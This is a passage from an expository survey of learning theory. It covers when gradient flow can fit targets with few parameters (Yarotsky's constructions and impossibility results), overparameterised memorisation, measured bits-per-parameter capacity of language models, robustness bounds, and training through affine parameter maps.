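He studies gradient flow, the version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The parameters start at zero and always move in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The loss is half the squared distance between the target f and the model's outputs Φ(w):

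L(w) = ½‖f − Φ(w)‖².

A target is learnable if the loss tends to zero as training continues, even if the parameters don't converge. *On non-approximability of zero loss global L^2 minimizers by gradient descent* (Chen and Muñoz Ewald, 2023) gives an example with one parameter w, the output w/(w² + 1) and the target 0. If training starts at a w between −1 and 1, w converges to 0. If it starts above 1, w grows without bound, roughly like the fourth root of time, but the loss still tends to zero.

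Making every target learnable is easy when the number of parameters W is at least the target dimension d, but difficult when W is less than d. In the easy case, we can use a linear model whose outputs fill the target space. Its loss is bowl-shaped with a minimum of zero, and gradient flow converges to that minimum.

### One parameter cannot turn back

For a given target, the slope of the loss at each value of a single parameter w is fixed. If training moves w up through some value, it can't later move w down through that value. Therefore, w either approaches a finite number or goes to plus or minus infinity.

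So the only learnable targets are the points on the curve of outputs and its limits at the two ends, if those limits exist. A smooth curve has zero d-dimensional volume when d is 2 or more, and adding at most two points doesn't change that, so the set of learnable targets has measure zero.

Kronecker's curve, with outputs sin w and sin(√2·w), passes very close to the target (0, 1) at w = 6π. But gradient flow from w = 0 stops at w ≈ 0.48, where the outputs are about 0.46 and 0.63 and the distance to the target is 0.59. Reaching 6π from there would require increasing the loss, which gradient flow never does.

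### A loss barrier around the starting point

With more parameters the path has room to turn, but some targets close to the start remain out of reach. A model with the outputs (w, w²) is enough to show why. At w = 0, small changes in w move the output only sideways. The target (0, 0.25) lies directly above the starting output, and the squared distance to it is

w² + (w² − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.5w² + w⁴.

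The squared distance is smallest at w = 0, so training that starts there never changes w. Training also gets stuck for nearby targets. For the target (0.01, 0.25), the squared distance is 0.0626 at the start and at least 0.0657 at w = 0.1 and w = −0.1. Because the loss can't rise, w stays between these two values. The second output therefore never exceeds 0.01, so the error is always at least 0.24.

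Yarotsky proves that every model with fewer parameters (W) than target dimensions (d) has a ball of trapped targets, provided that the model has continuous second derivatives and that its parameters initially move the output in W independent directions. Because W is less than d, some direction in target space is perpendicular to all of these. If a target lies in that direction from the initial output, and is close enough relative to how sharply the outputs curve, the loss rises whichever way the parameters move, which forms a barrier around the starting parameters. A barrier also encloses them for every target in a small ball around this one. Parameters beyond the barrier might fit these targets very closely, but gradient descent never reaches them.

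The learnable targets of such a model are therefore not dense. If the targets come from a distribution that gives every ball positive probability, as a normal distribution does, the chance of learning a random target is less than 1.

### Every sphere contains an unlearnable target

Unlearnable targets also occur everywhere in target space, not just near where gradient descent starts. Yarotsky proves that for a model with W parameters, any set of targets that is a continuous one-to-one copy of a W-dimensional sphere contains at least one unlearnable target. With one parameter, this applies to every closed loop of targets that doesn't cross itself. With two, it applies to the surface of every ball, however small or deformed.

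Suppose W = 2 and every target on a sphere of radius 1 is learnable. If we train on each target for a time t, the parameters we reach depend continuously on the target. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, there are two opposite targets with the same parameters at time t, and so the same output. These targets are 2 apart, so the output is at least 1 away from one of them.

The pair may be different at each moment, so the proof needs one more step. The sphere is compact and the loss never rises during training. If the loss tends to zero for every target on the sphere, then there is a single time by which it is below 0.1 for all of them. But at that time some target has an error of at least 1 and therefore a loss of at least 0.5, which is a contradiction.

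When W is less than d, every ball of targets contains small spheres of this kind, so the unlearnable targets are dense. A set of learnable targets can still have a large volume, but it cannot contain a whole ball.

### Two parameters that learn almost everything

Yarotsky's main theorem is that two parameters are enough to learn nearly all of a set of targets, if we know their distribution in advance. For any probability distribution on a target space of finite dimension d, and any ε > 0, he constructs an infinitely differentiable two-parameter model that learns a target drawn from that distribution with probability greater than 1 − ε. For example, the target could be a linear function of a million inputs whose coefficients are drawn independently from a normal distribution.

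This is consistent with the measure-zero result because the model still produces almost no target exactly. One of its parameters grows forever during training, and the outputs approach the target without having to equal it.

It is hard for one fixed map to send each path the right way, because the same setting of the two parameters, u and v, lies on the paths towards a huge number of different targets. For a fixed u, varying v traces a curve in target space, and increasing u deforms this curve. Yarotsky stretches the model in the u direction so much that v adjusts far faster than u, which keeps the output close to the point on the current curve nearest the target. u keeps increasing as long as the deformation brings that point closer to the target.

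The construction begins with a box that contains a randomly drawn target with probability greater than 1 − ε/2. A simple linear stage brings the curve alongside one edge of the box. After that, each stage works on two coordinates at a time, so we can picture it on a flat sheet. (If the whole target space were flat, with d = 2, an ordinary linear model would do.)

Suppose that the targets fill a square with sides of length 1 and that the curve runs just below the bottom edge. For the target (0.26, 0.8), v has already settled so that the output is directly below the target, at about (0.26, 0). The horizontal coordinate is right, and the vertical one is off by 0.8. Now divide the square into ten vertical strips, each 0.1 wide. The target is in the strip between 0.2 and 0.3. The stage has two parts:

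1. **Gathering.** As u increases, the piece of the curve below this strip tilts until it rises at 45 degrees, from (0.2, 0) to (0.3, 0.1). The point nearest to the target slides up the slope, and the output ends up at the top, near (0.3, 0.1). The same happens to the output for almost every other target in the strip.
2. **Spreading.** The top of the slope grows upwards into a thin finger along the right-hand edge of the strip. The output rides on the fingertip until it is level with the target. It then slips onto the side of the finger and stays there while the tip continues upwards. The output is now about (0.3, 0.8).

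The error has fallen from 0.8 to 0.04. Neighbouring strips form mirror-image pairs, so the strip between 0.3 and 0.4 uses the other side of the same finger.

The side of the finger now runs along the edge of a tall, narrow box, just as the original curve ran along the edge of the square. The next stage repeats the process sideways, cutting the box into slices, say 0.001 high, and growing horizontal fingers between them. This corrects the horizontal coordinate and leaves a vertical error of at most about 0.001. In a target space with more dimensions, the stages correct one coordinate at a time, cycling through them all infinitely often. The boxes shrink in every direction, so the error tends to zero.

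### The targets that get stuck

Training fails at the first stage for some targets in the square. If a target is too low, the nearest point on the slope is partway up, so the output never reaches the top. The rising curve can also pass a low target, and training then stops. The construction therefore excludes a band along the bottom of the square, with a height twice the width of each strip. It also excludes narrow gaps between the strips, because v changes too slowly for targets almost directly above the foot of a slope.

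The band takes up 20% of the square with ten strips and 0.2% with a thousand. If we cut finely enough, we can limit the lost probability to ε/4 at the first stage, ε/8 at the second and so on, for a total of at most ε/2. A distribution might put positive probability exactly on a cut, but shifting the original box slightly avoids this.

The targets that remain after every stage form a Cantor set. The best-known Cantor set comes from removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever, which leaves a set of zero length. If the share removed shrinks quickly enough from stage to stage, the remaining set can keep nearly all of the original length, even though it contains no interval. Yarotsky's set is a many-dimensional version that has nearly all of the probability but contains no sphere, as the sphere theorem requires. Every target in it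 has unlearnable targets arbitrarily close to it.

The construction isn't a practical way to save parameters. In the earlier example with 600,000 image scores, each stage corrects one coordinate, so training needs about 600,000 stages to correct every score once. By the bit budget, u and v together would need about four million bits to fit all the scores to one part in a hundred. Training would also be slow. Yarotsky shows that gradient flow needs a time of at least R²/L₀ to move the parameters a distance R, where L₀ is the initial loss, and stretching the model in the u direction makes R larger. Ordinary gradient descent takes finite steps, which would also have to be small enough not to jump from one finger to another.

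### Why ordinary formulas don't achieve this

Yarotsky's model consists of infinitely many stages, and no single elementary formula describes it. He conjectures that any model described by such a formula, with W less than d, learns only a set of targets with measure zero.

He proves the conjecture for Pfaffian models. Every learnable target is either reachable or a limit of reachable targets, and for a Pfaffian model with too few parameters these targets have measure zero. No Pfaffian formula could copy the construction with fingers, because Khovanskii's theorem puts a fixed limit on how many times a straight line can cross them. In the construction, a line across the square crosses every finger in its way, and the number of fingers grows from stage to stage.

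The same conclusion holds for ReLU networks and all other tame models. If an ordinary network has fewer parameters than the target has dimensions, then for almost every target, gradient flow cannot bring the loss to zero, no matter where it starts or how long it runs.

Chen and Muñoz Ewald argue for a similar result from how training changes the outputs. At any moment, the outputs can move in at most W independent directions, and training stops when the remaining error is perpendicular to all of them. They conclude that ReLU networks with W less than d can't reach zero loss on generic training inputs. The argument is incomplete because it only covers training that stops at some parameter setting, and in their own example the parameters grow forever. The conclusion is also too broad, because the deep networks of Vardi and colleagues fit class labels exactly on any well-separated inputs with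 far fewer parameters than examples.

Formulas with unbounded sines need a separate argument, since the limit points of Kronecker's curve fill the whole square. While both outputs are between −0.9 and 0.9, the curve moves at a speed of at least 0.75 per unit of w, and its curvature is bounded. So where it passes very close to a target without touching it, the curve is nearly straight, and the loss rises on both sides of the nearest point. If training gets this close, it is trapped there, even though the curve passes closer to the target elsewhere. Apart from targets on the edge of the square, gradient flow can therefore learn only those that lie exactly on the curve.

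Yarotsky proves the conjecture for every model with W less than d whose outputs are sines of fixed weighted sums of the parameters. It remains open for more complicated formulas with unbounded sines. Fan and colleagues mention that in 2025 Wang and colleagues found that a universal network of fixed size could be trained in practice. That doesn't refute the conjecture, because a network can do well on chosen targets without driving the loss to zero for a set of targets with positive volume.

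### Trapping in sine models that people train

Gradient descent is known to get trapped this way when fitting sine waves to data. In *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent*, Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2022) write that finding a frequency by gradient descent is "often impossible" because the error has so many local minima. They avoid the problem by replacing the sine with a complex exponential during training.

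*Quantum Sinusoidal Neural Networks* (2024) gives a small example in which training can get trapped even though an exact fit exists. The model is sin(w₁x) + sin(w₂x), and the four training examples come from the function 2·sin x, so w₁ = w₂ = 1 fits them perfectly. A plot of the loss shows eight shallow valleys besides this solution, and training usually ends in one of them.

*How Far Can a Trainable Frequency Move?* (Poppel, Baumann et al., 2026) measures how close the starting frequency must be to the target in resolution steps. One step is the change in frequency that adds one full oscillation over the range of inputs. It proves that gradient flow brings a single wave to the target frequency if the wave starts within half a step of it, the wave's amplitude always adapts optimally, and the target is at least one step from zero. Training usually fails from farther away. In simulated quantum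 circuits that started from the customary frequencies, training reached targets 1.3 to 2 steps away in at most 12% of runs.

The remedy is to start with a grid of frequencies, so that one is within half a step of any target frequency. On targets made of three waves, 84% of fits succeeded with the grid, compared with 69% with the best random start. A non-quantum model depended on its starting frequencies in the same way.

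### Open questions

Yarotsky's theorem for two parameters covers only finite-dimensional target spaces, while his negative results also hold when the dimension d is infinite. It is not known whether two parameters could learn almost all targets from a distribution over functions on a continuum of inputs. It is also not known whether a model could learn all but a small volume of the whole unbounded target space, because the construction must start from a bounded box. The loss-barrier theorem might also fail for models whose parameters don't move the output in W independent directions at the start.

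Little is known about models whose number of parameters, W, is between two and d. A larger W weakens the restriction from the sphere theorem, since a set can contain circles and ordinary spheres without containing any sphere of higher dimension. Yarotsky therefore expects learnable sets to become larger and more regular as W grows.

Experiments with standard models fit the idea that d is an important threshold. A k × k unitary matrix, which represents an operation on a quantum computer, has k² real dimensions. *Learning Unitaries by Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that training to match such a matrix converged to the target with k² or more parameters and levelled off at a positive loss with fewer.

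Gradient descent can fail to learn a target even when the model has enough parameters to represent it. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) generated targets with a small ReLU network and trained a second network of the same size to match them. They proved that the loss can have local minima above zero for networks with 6 to 20 neurons, and in their experiments training often ended in one. Giving the second network a few more neurons made this much rarer.

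No later paper appears to have settled Yarotsky's questions, but Robin, Scaman and Lelarge (2025) made progress on a related problem, in which the target stays fixed and the network grows. In *Random Sparse Lifts*, they distinguish the size a network needs to represent a target to within a given error from the size it needs for gradient flow to find such a fit. The second size could be far larger, but they prove that for a broad class of networks with random, sparse connections, it is finite whenever the first size is finite.

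The proof relies on the fact that a large sparse network contains many small networks that already compute useful features of the target. The last layer only has to select them, and because each neuron feeds few others, small weight changes can't disrupt all of them at once. The required size doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so W can be smaller than d. However, the proof guarantees a low loss, but not zero loss, and its bound on training time is weak, allowing a tenfold reduction in excess loss to take a thousand times as long. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) proves a comparable result for networks with one wide hidden layer, assuming that training converges for an infinitely wide version.

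Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, keep the network's size fixed. They divide training into many short moves and prove that training ends near the best possible function, under smoothness conditions similar to those of the loss-barrier theorem. But they assume the network can approximate the result of each move to within a given error, so their theorem doesn't determine which targets a small network can learn.

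## Networks with more parameters than training examples

If a network has too few parameters to fit N training examples with one real output each, we can add more until the number of parameters, W, exceeds N. Many image classifiers have more parameters than training examples. If such a network can fit its training set exactly, it can usually do so in infinitely many ways.

### Two parameters and one equation

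A model that multiplies its input x by two weights, u and v, outputs uvx. Fitting a single training example with x = 1 and y = 1 exactly requires uv = 1. The solutions (u, v), which include (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−4, −¼), form a hyperbola. A hyperbola is a curve, so the set of exact fits has dimension 1, which equals W − N = 2 − 1.

The Jacobian explains this. Here it is a single row of derivatives, (v, u), which has rank 1 unless both weights are zero. At (1, 1), increasing both weights slightly raises the output and decreasing both lowers it, so the model can reach every target near 1. Increasing u and decreasing v by the same tiny amount hardly changes the output, so the hyperbola runs in that direction. In general, if the Jacobian has rank N at an exact fit, the implicit function theorem guarantees that every nearby target is reachable and that the exact fits around that point form a smooth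 surface of dimension W − N.

The target 0 is an exception. The solutions of uv = 0 are two lines, which don't form a smooth curve where they cross at the origin. The Jacobian is zero there. Changing the target from 0 to 0.001 turns the lines into a hyperbola. Some targets have no solutions. For example, a model with the output u² + v² fits the target 1 at every point on the unit circle but can't fit −1.

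Cooper (2018) proves in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that this small case is typical. If a network has a smooth activation function and more parameters than examples, its exact fits form a smooth, possibly empty surface of dimension W − N, though the labels may first need an arbitrarily small change. By Sard's theorem, the lists of labels that need this change have measure zero. Sard's theorem requires a very smooth model when W is larger than N, so the proof doesn't cover the ReLU directly. But within each region of weights where no neuron switches on or off, a ReLU network's outputs are polynomials in its weights, so the argument works there.

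*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) restates the result for k outputs per example, where the dimension is W − kN, so W > N isn't always enough when k > 1.

Cooper also describes how the loss around an exact fit curves upwards in N directions and is flat in the other W − N. For example, at (1, 1), the second derivative of the squared error (uv − 1)² is 4 across the hyperbola uv = 1 and 0 along it. Earlier measurements on trained networks had shown a similar pattern, with most curvatures close to zero.

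The theorem does not establish whether an exact fit exists. Cooper proves that one does if the last hidden layer has at least N neurons, for example 50,000 neurons for 50,000 photographs. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* predicts that exact fits also exist at much smaller widths, the widths most real networks have, but does not prove this. Narrow layers can make an exact fit impossible, however large W is.

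Extra parameters also help training. The gradient of the squared error is the list of errors multiplied by the transposed Jacobian. If the Jacobian has rank N, this product is zero only when every error is zero, so gradient descent can't stop while any error remains. With W below N, some nonzero errors always produce a zero gradient. Even with W above N, the rank can fall below N at some parameter settings. For example, gradient descent on the model uvx never leaves u = v = 0 if it starts there.

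Many convergence proofs avoid this problem by assuming the network is so wide that its Jacobian barely changes during training. Zheng and colleagues review several of these proofs. One of the less demanding results, for shallow networks, requires the number of parameters W to exceed N², where N is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, that means more than 2.5 billion parameters, although a thousandth of that is plenty in practice.

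### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much standard image classifiers can memorise. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which belong to ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained several networks without adjusting the training settings. These are the results without weight decay or other explicit measures against overfitting:

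| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

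Guessing gives a test accuracy of 10%. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random noise. They started converging on these sooner than on real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images are farther apart from one another.

On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

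All the CIFAR-10 networks have at least 24 parameters per image. The smallest has a last hidden layer about a hundredth as wide as Cooper's construction requires, which fits the expectation that the layer doesn't need to be that wide. However, these networks only had to give the right category the highest score, which is much easier than matching ten real numbers per image.

The experiment was a problem for the learning theory of the time. Several standard results limit the gap between training and test accuracy based on how well a model can fit random labels. If the model fits them almost perfectly, these results allow any gap. Yet the same Inception network, trained on true labels, classified about 86% of new images correctly. Explicit measures against overfitting didn't explain this either, since adding weight decay and random cropping raised accuracy only to about 89%.

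When many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, test accuracy depends on which set training finds. Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, which it fits exactly when w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Gradient descent from (0, 0) can move only in the direction (1, 2), so it ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the solution closest to the origin. The weights (5, 0) fit the example equally well, but for the new input (2, 1) they give 10 instead of 4.

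Zhang and colleagues found that the smallest solution that fits the training labels exactly can predict well. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, it had a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6% but increased the size of the solution from about 220 to 390, so a smaller solution doesn't always predict better.

### Too few parameters for all possible inputs

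Each new training example normally reduces the dimension of the set of parameter values that fit the data exactly by one for each output. With ten scores per image, the small Inception network has more parameters than target scores for up to about 165,000 images. With more images than that, almost every list of real-valued target scores is impossible for it to fit exactly.

No finite network has enough parameters to fit every function on a continuum of inputs. This remains true when the inputs are limited to digital images. A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images and 2 to the power of that number ways to sort them into two categories. A network with 1.65 million 32-bit parameters has only about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings.

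Whether a network is overparameterised therefore depends on what it has to fit. These networks have more than enough parameters to fit the photographs in their training set, but far too few to fit arbitrary functions on all photographs.

### More tokens than parameters

Large language models often have fewer parameters than training examples. A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so every token is a training example. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, whereas the small Inception network had 33 parameters per image. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters trained on the same text would still have about nine tokens per parameter.

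Tokens come from a finite list, so the measure-zero argument doesn't apply to them. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the networks of Yang and Yang would need only about four million parameters to memorise 15 trillion well-separated examples, but single weights would have to hold long strings of digits. How much a trained model can memorise depends on how many bits its parameters actually store.

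### Measuring bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues measured this with random strings of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. No string helps to predict another, and a model can predict one better than chance only if it has stored something about it.

A model that assigns probability p to a string can be used to compress the string into log₂(1/p) bits. If a trained model compresses a training string from 704 bits to 100, it has stored 604 bits about that string. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits across all the training strings, and trained each model on larger and larger sets of strings until the total stopped growing. They took the highest total as the model's capacity.

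For transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. These figures are lower limits, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most information.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted facts instead of strings. They invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers, and trained models on short biographies that worded these facts in varied ways. Each person's facts, excluding the name, contain about 48 bits of information. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. These figures count knowledge that a model can use in other contexts, such as answering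 a question about someone's birthday, which may be one reason they are lower than the figure for strings.

Reducing each trained parameter to 8 bits didn't lower the capacity, but reducing it to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. Starting every useful passage with a special token raised this to half.

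Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned too little. The researchers searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that recalls every fact in a random list, and found that the required width grows only logarithmically with the number of facts. A width of 19, with 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, was enough for 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities.

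The parameter count has to include the embedding table, though, which stores 19 trainable numbers for each entity and relation, about 316,000 in all, and grows with the number of facts. Each fact specifies one of 16,640 entities, which takes about 14 bits, so the whole list contains 700,000 bits. Dividing by all 321,000 parameters gives 2.2 bits per parameter. For lists of 1,560 facts or more, the figure was always between 2.04 and 2.19, close to the result of Allen-Zhu and Li.

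Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string measurement on a pretrained model with 2.2 million parameters. When they trained all the weights, the model stored 3.95 bits per parameter. They also froze the model and trained only low-rank corrections to its weight matrices, a method called LoRA. The corrections stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. With about 37,000 trainable parameters, corrections to the feedforward layers stored 50% more than corrections to the attention layers.

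Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a much lower figure of about 0.785 bits per parameter for small transformers that had to memorise random labels.

| Measurement | What the model stores | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | Random strings | 3.95 |
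| Tan and colleagues, LoRA | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in varied wording | 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all recalled | 2.04 to 2.19 for longer lists |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

A model probably needs more capacity to store text that can continue in several ways. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) calculates that a simple linear memory needs about k times as much capacity to store k possible continuations of a context as to store one.

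Full-sized models provide indirect evidence too. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. The share of correct answers rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though newer models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. This suggests that better training hasn't much reduced the number of parameters needed to store a fact, but the test doesn't measure how many bits a model stores, and a model's accuracy also depends on which facts its training text contained.

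### An 8-billion-parameter model and its training text

A model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 2 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter. The higher capacity is one bit for every 520 of its 15 trillion training tokens. If each token contained just 2 bits that the model couldn't predict from general patterns, the text would contain 30 trillion such bits, about a thousand times the higher capacity.

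This calculation applies a capacity measured on models with at most 20 million parameters to a model 400 times larger. But the true capacity would have to be hundreds of times higher than the measured one for the model to memorise most of its training text.

A model can still store a great deal of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of factual knowledge, which a 7-billion-parameter model could store at 2 bits per parameter. The limit applies only to the total amount stored, so a model can memorise particular passages word for word, especially ones that occur often.

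Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of ordinary text with duplicates removed. As the amount of information in the text approached a model's capacity, the loss on new text rose. Once the information exceeded that capacity, the loss fell quickly, and the models stored less about individual passages. One explanation is that a model that cannot store every passage has to use patterns that many passages share.

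A model with enough parameters to memorise its training answers doesn't always do so before learning the general rule. Song and Ye trained transformers on half of all possible division problems modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, so at the measured capacity about 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorise them. Across the primes they tested, some models above the estimated threshold for their prime learned the rule without memorising the answers first.

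Song and Ye explain this by comparing how fast a model memorises with how fast it learns the rule. The time a model needs to memorise random labels depends mainly on the share of its capacity they fill. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data for labels that fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 for labels that fill half. A model only moderately larger than necessary memorises slowly, so it may learn the rule first. Much larger models memorise quickly and often learn the rule only later, a delay known as grokking.

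### Why a smooth fit costs more

Fitting the training examples puts no limit on how sharply the output changes between them. Image classifiers often change their answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. One way to prevent this is to limit the slope of the network's output with respect to its input. If the output is +1 or −1 at an example and the slope is at most L, the output can't change sign within a distance 1/L of the example.

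A network that fits its training data with relatively few parameters can be extremely steep. The network with 2N + n parameters, where n is the input dimension, projects all the inputs onto a line. If 50,000 inputs lie within a distance 1 of the origin, their positions on the line are about 0.00004 apart on average. If two neighbours this far apart have the labels +1 and −1, the slope between them is about 50,000.

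We could instead place a separate round bump at each input. If the inputs are far apart, the bumps can be wide and gentle. But each bump's position takes n numbers, so the network needs about N·n parameters.

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves that a factor of about n is unavoidable under certain assumptions. The main assumption, isoperimetry, is that a function with a limited slope is rarely far from its average value. This holds, for example, for points drawn at random from the surface of a high-dimensional ball. If the ball has radius 1, a function with slope at most L differs from its average by 1 or more with probability at most about e^(−cn/L²), for some constant c.

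The reason for the extra factor is easiest to see when the labels are +1 or −1 at random:

1. Take one fixed function with slope at most L. Its average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. About N/2 examples have that label, so the chance that the function fits them all is at most about e^(−cnN/(2L²)).
2. A model with W parameters offers many functions. If the parameters have a limited size and small changes to them have small effects, a grid of K^W settings represents all these functions closely enough, for some number K.
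3. One of these functions can fit the labels with a reasonable chance only if K^W is at least about e^(cnN/(2L²)). Taking logarithms shows that W·log K must be at least about cnN/(2L²).

Ignoring the logarithm, the slope L is therefore at least of order √(nN/W). Keeping L below a constant requires on the order of nN parameters, while an ordinary fit to real values requires about N. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also covers functions that memorise noisy labels only partly, enough to bring the training error below the noise level.

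For 50,000 images with 3,072 numbers each, nN is about 154 million. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the minimum slope is about 55 with 50,000 parameters, 10 with the small Inception network's 1.65 million, and 1 with 154 million. But real images may not satisfy the assumption. If they lie near a surface of dimension r, the same calculation gives roughly √(rN/W), which can be much smaller.

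The limit on parameter size is also necessary, because without it a few enormous or extremely precise parameters could select from too many functions for the count in the second step to work. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the inputs and concludes that on the order of N parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general distributions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work extends the law from squared error to common classification losses.

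### Memorising with a safety margin

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, require the right label throughout a ball around each example, however steep the function is between the balls. Let ε be half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. Balls of radius ε just touch, so the radius has to be a fraction ρ of ε, with ρ between 0 and 1. For ReLU networks, the following numbers of parameters are enough, apart from constants and logarithms and when the input dimension n is at most about √N:

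| Robustness ratio ρ | Sufficient number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√n) | √N |
| From there to 1/(5√n) | N·n^(1/4)·√ρ |
| Above 1/(5√n) | N·n²·ρ⁴ |

In the middle range, the network may give the wrong label on an arbitrarily small part of each ball. Very small balls require no more parameters than memorising the examples alone, which also takes √N.

Larger balls need a wide first layer. Suppose the examples are the origin, labelled "no", and the n points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes, labelled "yes". Then ε is ½ and each ball has radius ρ/2. A first layer with m neurons responds to movement in at most m independent directions, and movement perpendicular to all of them doesn't change its output.

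If we keep only the part of each axis point's position that affects the layer's output, the squared lengths of these parts add up to at most m. At least one of them therefore has a length of at most √(m/n). If this is less than ρ, we can move the origin and that axis point towards each other, each staying within its ball, until the layer gives the same output for both. The network then also gives the same output for a "no" and a "yes". To prevent this, m must be at least ρ²n.

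For inputs with n coordinates, the first layer needs at least ρ²n neurons with n weights each, or ρ²n² parameters. With n = 3,072 and ρ = ½, it needs at least 768 neurons and about 2.4 million weights for a data set of 3,073 examples.

Kim and colleagues also use the VC dimension to prove a lower bound that grows like √N. When N is larger than n and ρ is around ½, the known lower bounds are of order n² + √N, while their construction uses on the order of N·n² parameters. The number of parameters needed for a large safety margin lies between the two.

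## Steering a large network through a few trainable numbers

We can train a large network by adjusting only a short list of numbers, which a fixed map turns into all the network's weights and biases. The network then has W trainable parameters and P weights and biases in total. For example, the map might turn two trainable numbers, z₁ and z₂, into the three weights z₁, z₁ + 2z₂ and 3 − z₂, so that W = 2 and P = 3.

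If the map from the W trainable numbers to the network's P weights is locally Lipschitz, and the network is too, then so is their combination. When W is smaller than the target dimension d, such a model can exactly fit almost none of the targets, even if P is in the billions. Without restrictions on the map, W imposes no limit of its own, because a map made of Peano curves can produce every setting of the weights from a single number.

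### Affine maps

Zhang therefore considers only affine maps, in which each weight is a constant plus a fixed weighted sum of the trainable numbers, as in the example above. Several common methods are affine, such as sharing one trainable weight among many connections, or training some weights and freezing the rest. LoRA isn't affine, because it multiplies two trainable matrices together, but it becomes affine if we freeze one of them.

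Zhang's theorem, from August 2026, concerns functions of n inputs that satisfy the Hölder condition with exponent α. We may choose the best ReLU network with at most P weights and biases, and the best affine map, but we have to fix both before we see the target. The worst-case error is then of order

(P · min{W, P})^(−α/n).

As long as W is at most P, the two counts multiply. For ten inputs, α = 1 and an error of 0.1, their product has to be about 10¹⁰ if we ignore constants:

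| Trainable parameters (W) | Total parameters (P) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 billion |
| 100 | 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 100,000 |

The last row matches Yarotsky's very deep networks, in which every weight can depend on the target. The first row is more surprising because the error tends to zero as the frozen part grows, even though W stays fixed at 4. This is consistent with the earlier result that a ReLU network with too few parameters has a minimum error for almost every target, because that result applies to one fixed network, and here P increases.

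The theorem requires W to be at least 4 and P to exceed a threshold that depends on n. With the constants in Zhang's proof, which he didn't try to optimise, this threshold is about 72 million for functions of one input and 4 × 10²² for functions of ten.

### Storing a function in four numbers

The construction behind the upper bound lists the target's values on a grid, in an order that keeps consecutive values within a small step of each other. Suppose that the step is 0.1 and the list is 0.52, 0.61, 0.58, 0.49. Rounding down to multiples of the step gives 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, so the list goes up once and then down twice. Four trainable numbers can store this:

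- the starting value, 0.5;
- the upward moves 1, 0, 0, written as the binary fraction 0.100, which is 0.5 in decimal;
- the downward moves 0, 1, 1, written as 0.011, which is 0.375;
- the step, 0.1.

To find the fourth value, frozen layers add up the first three digits of each fraction. This gives one move up and two down, so the output is 0.5 + 0.1 · (1 − 2) = 0.4, which is within one step of 0.49.

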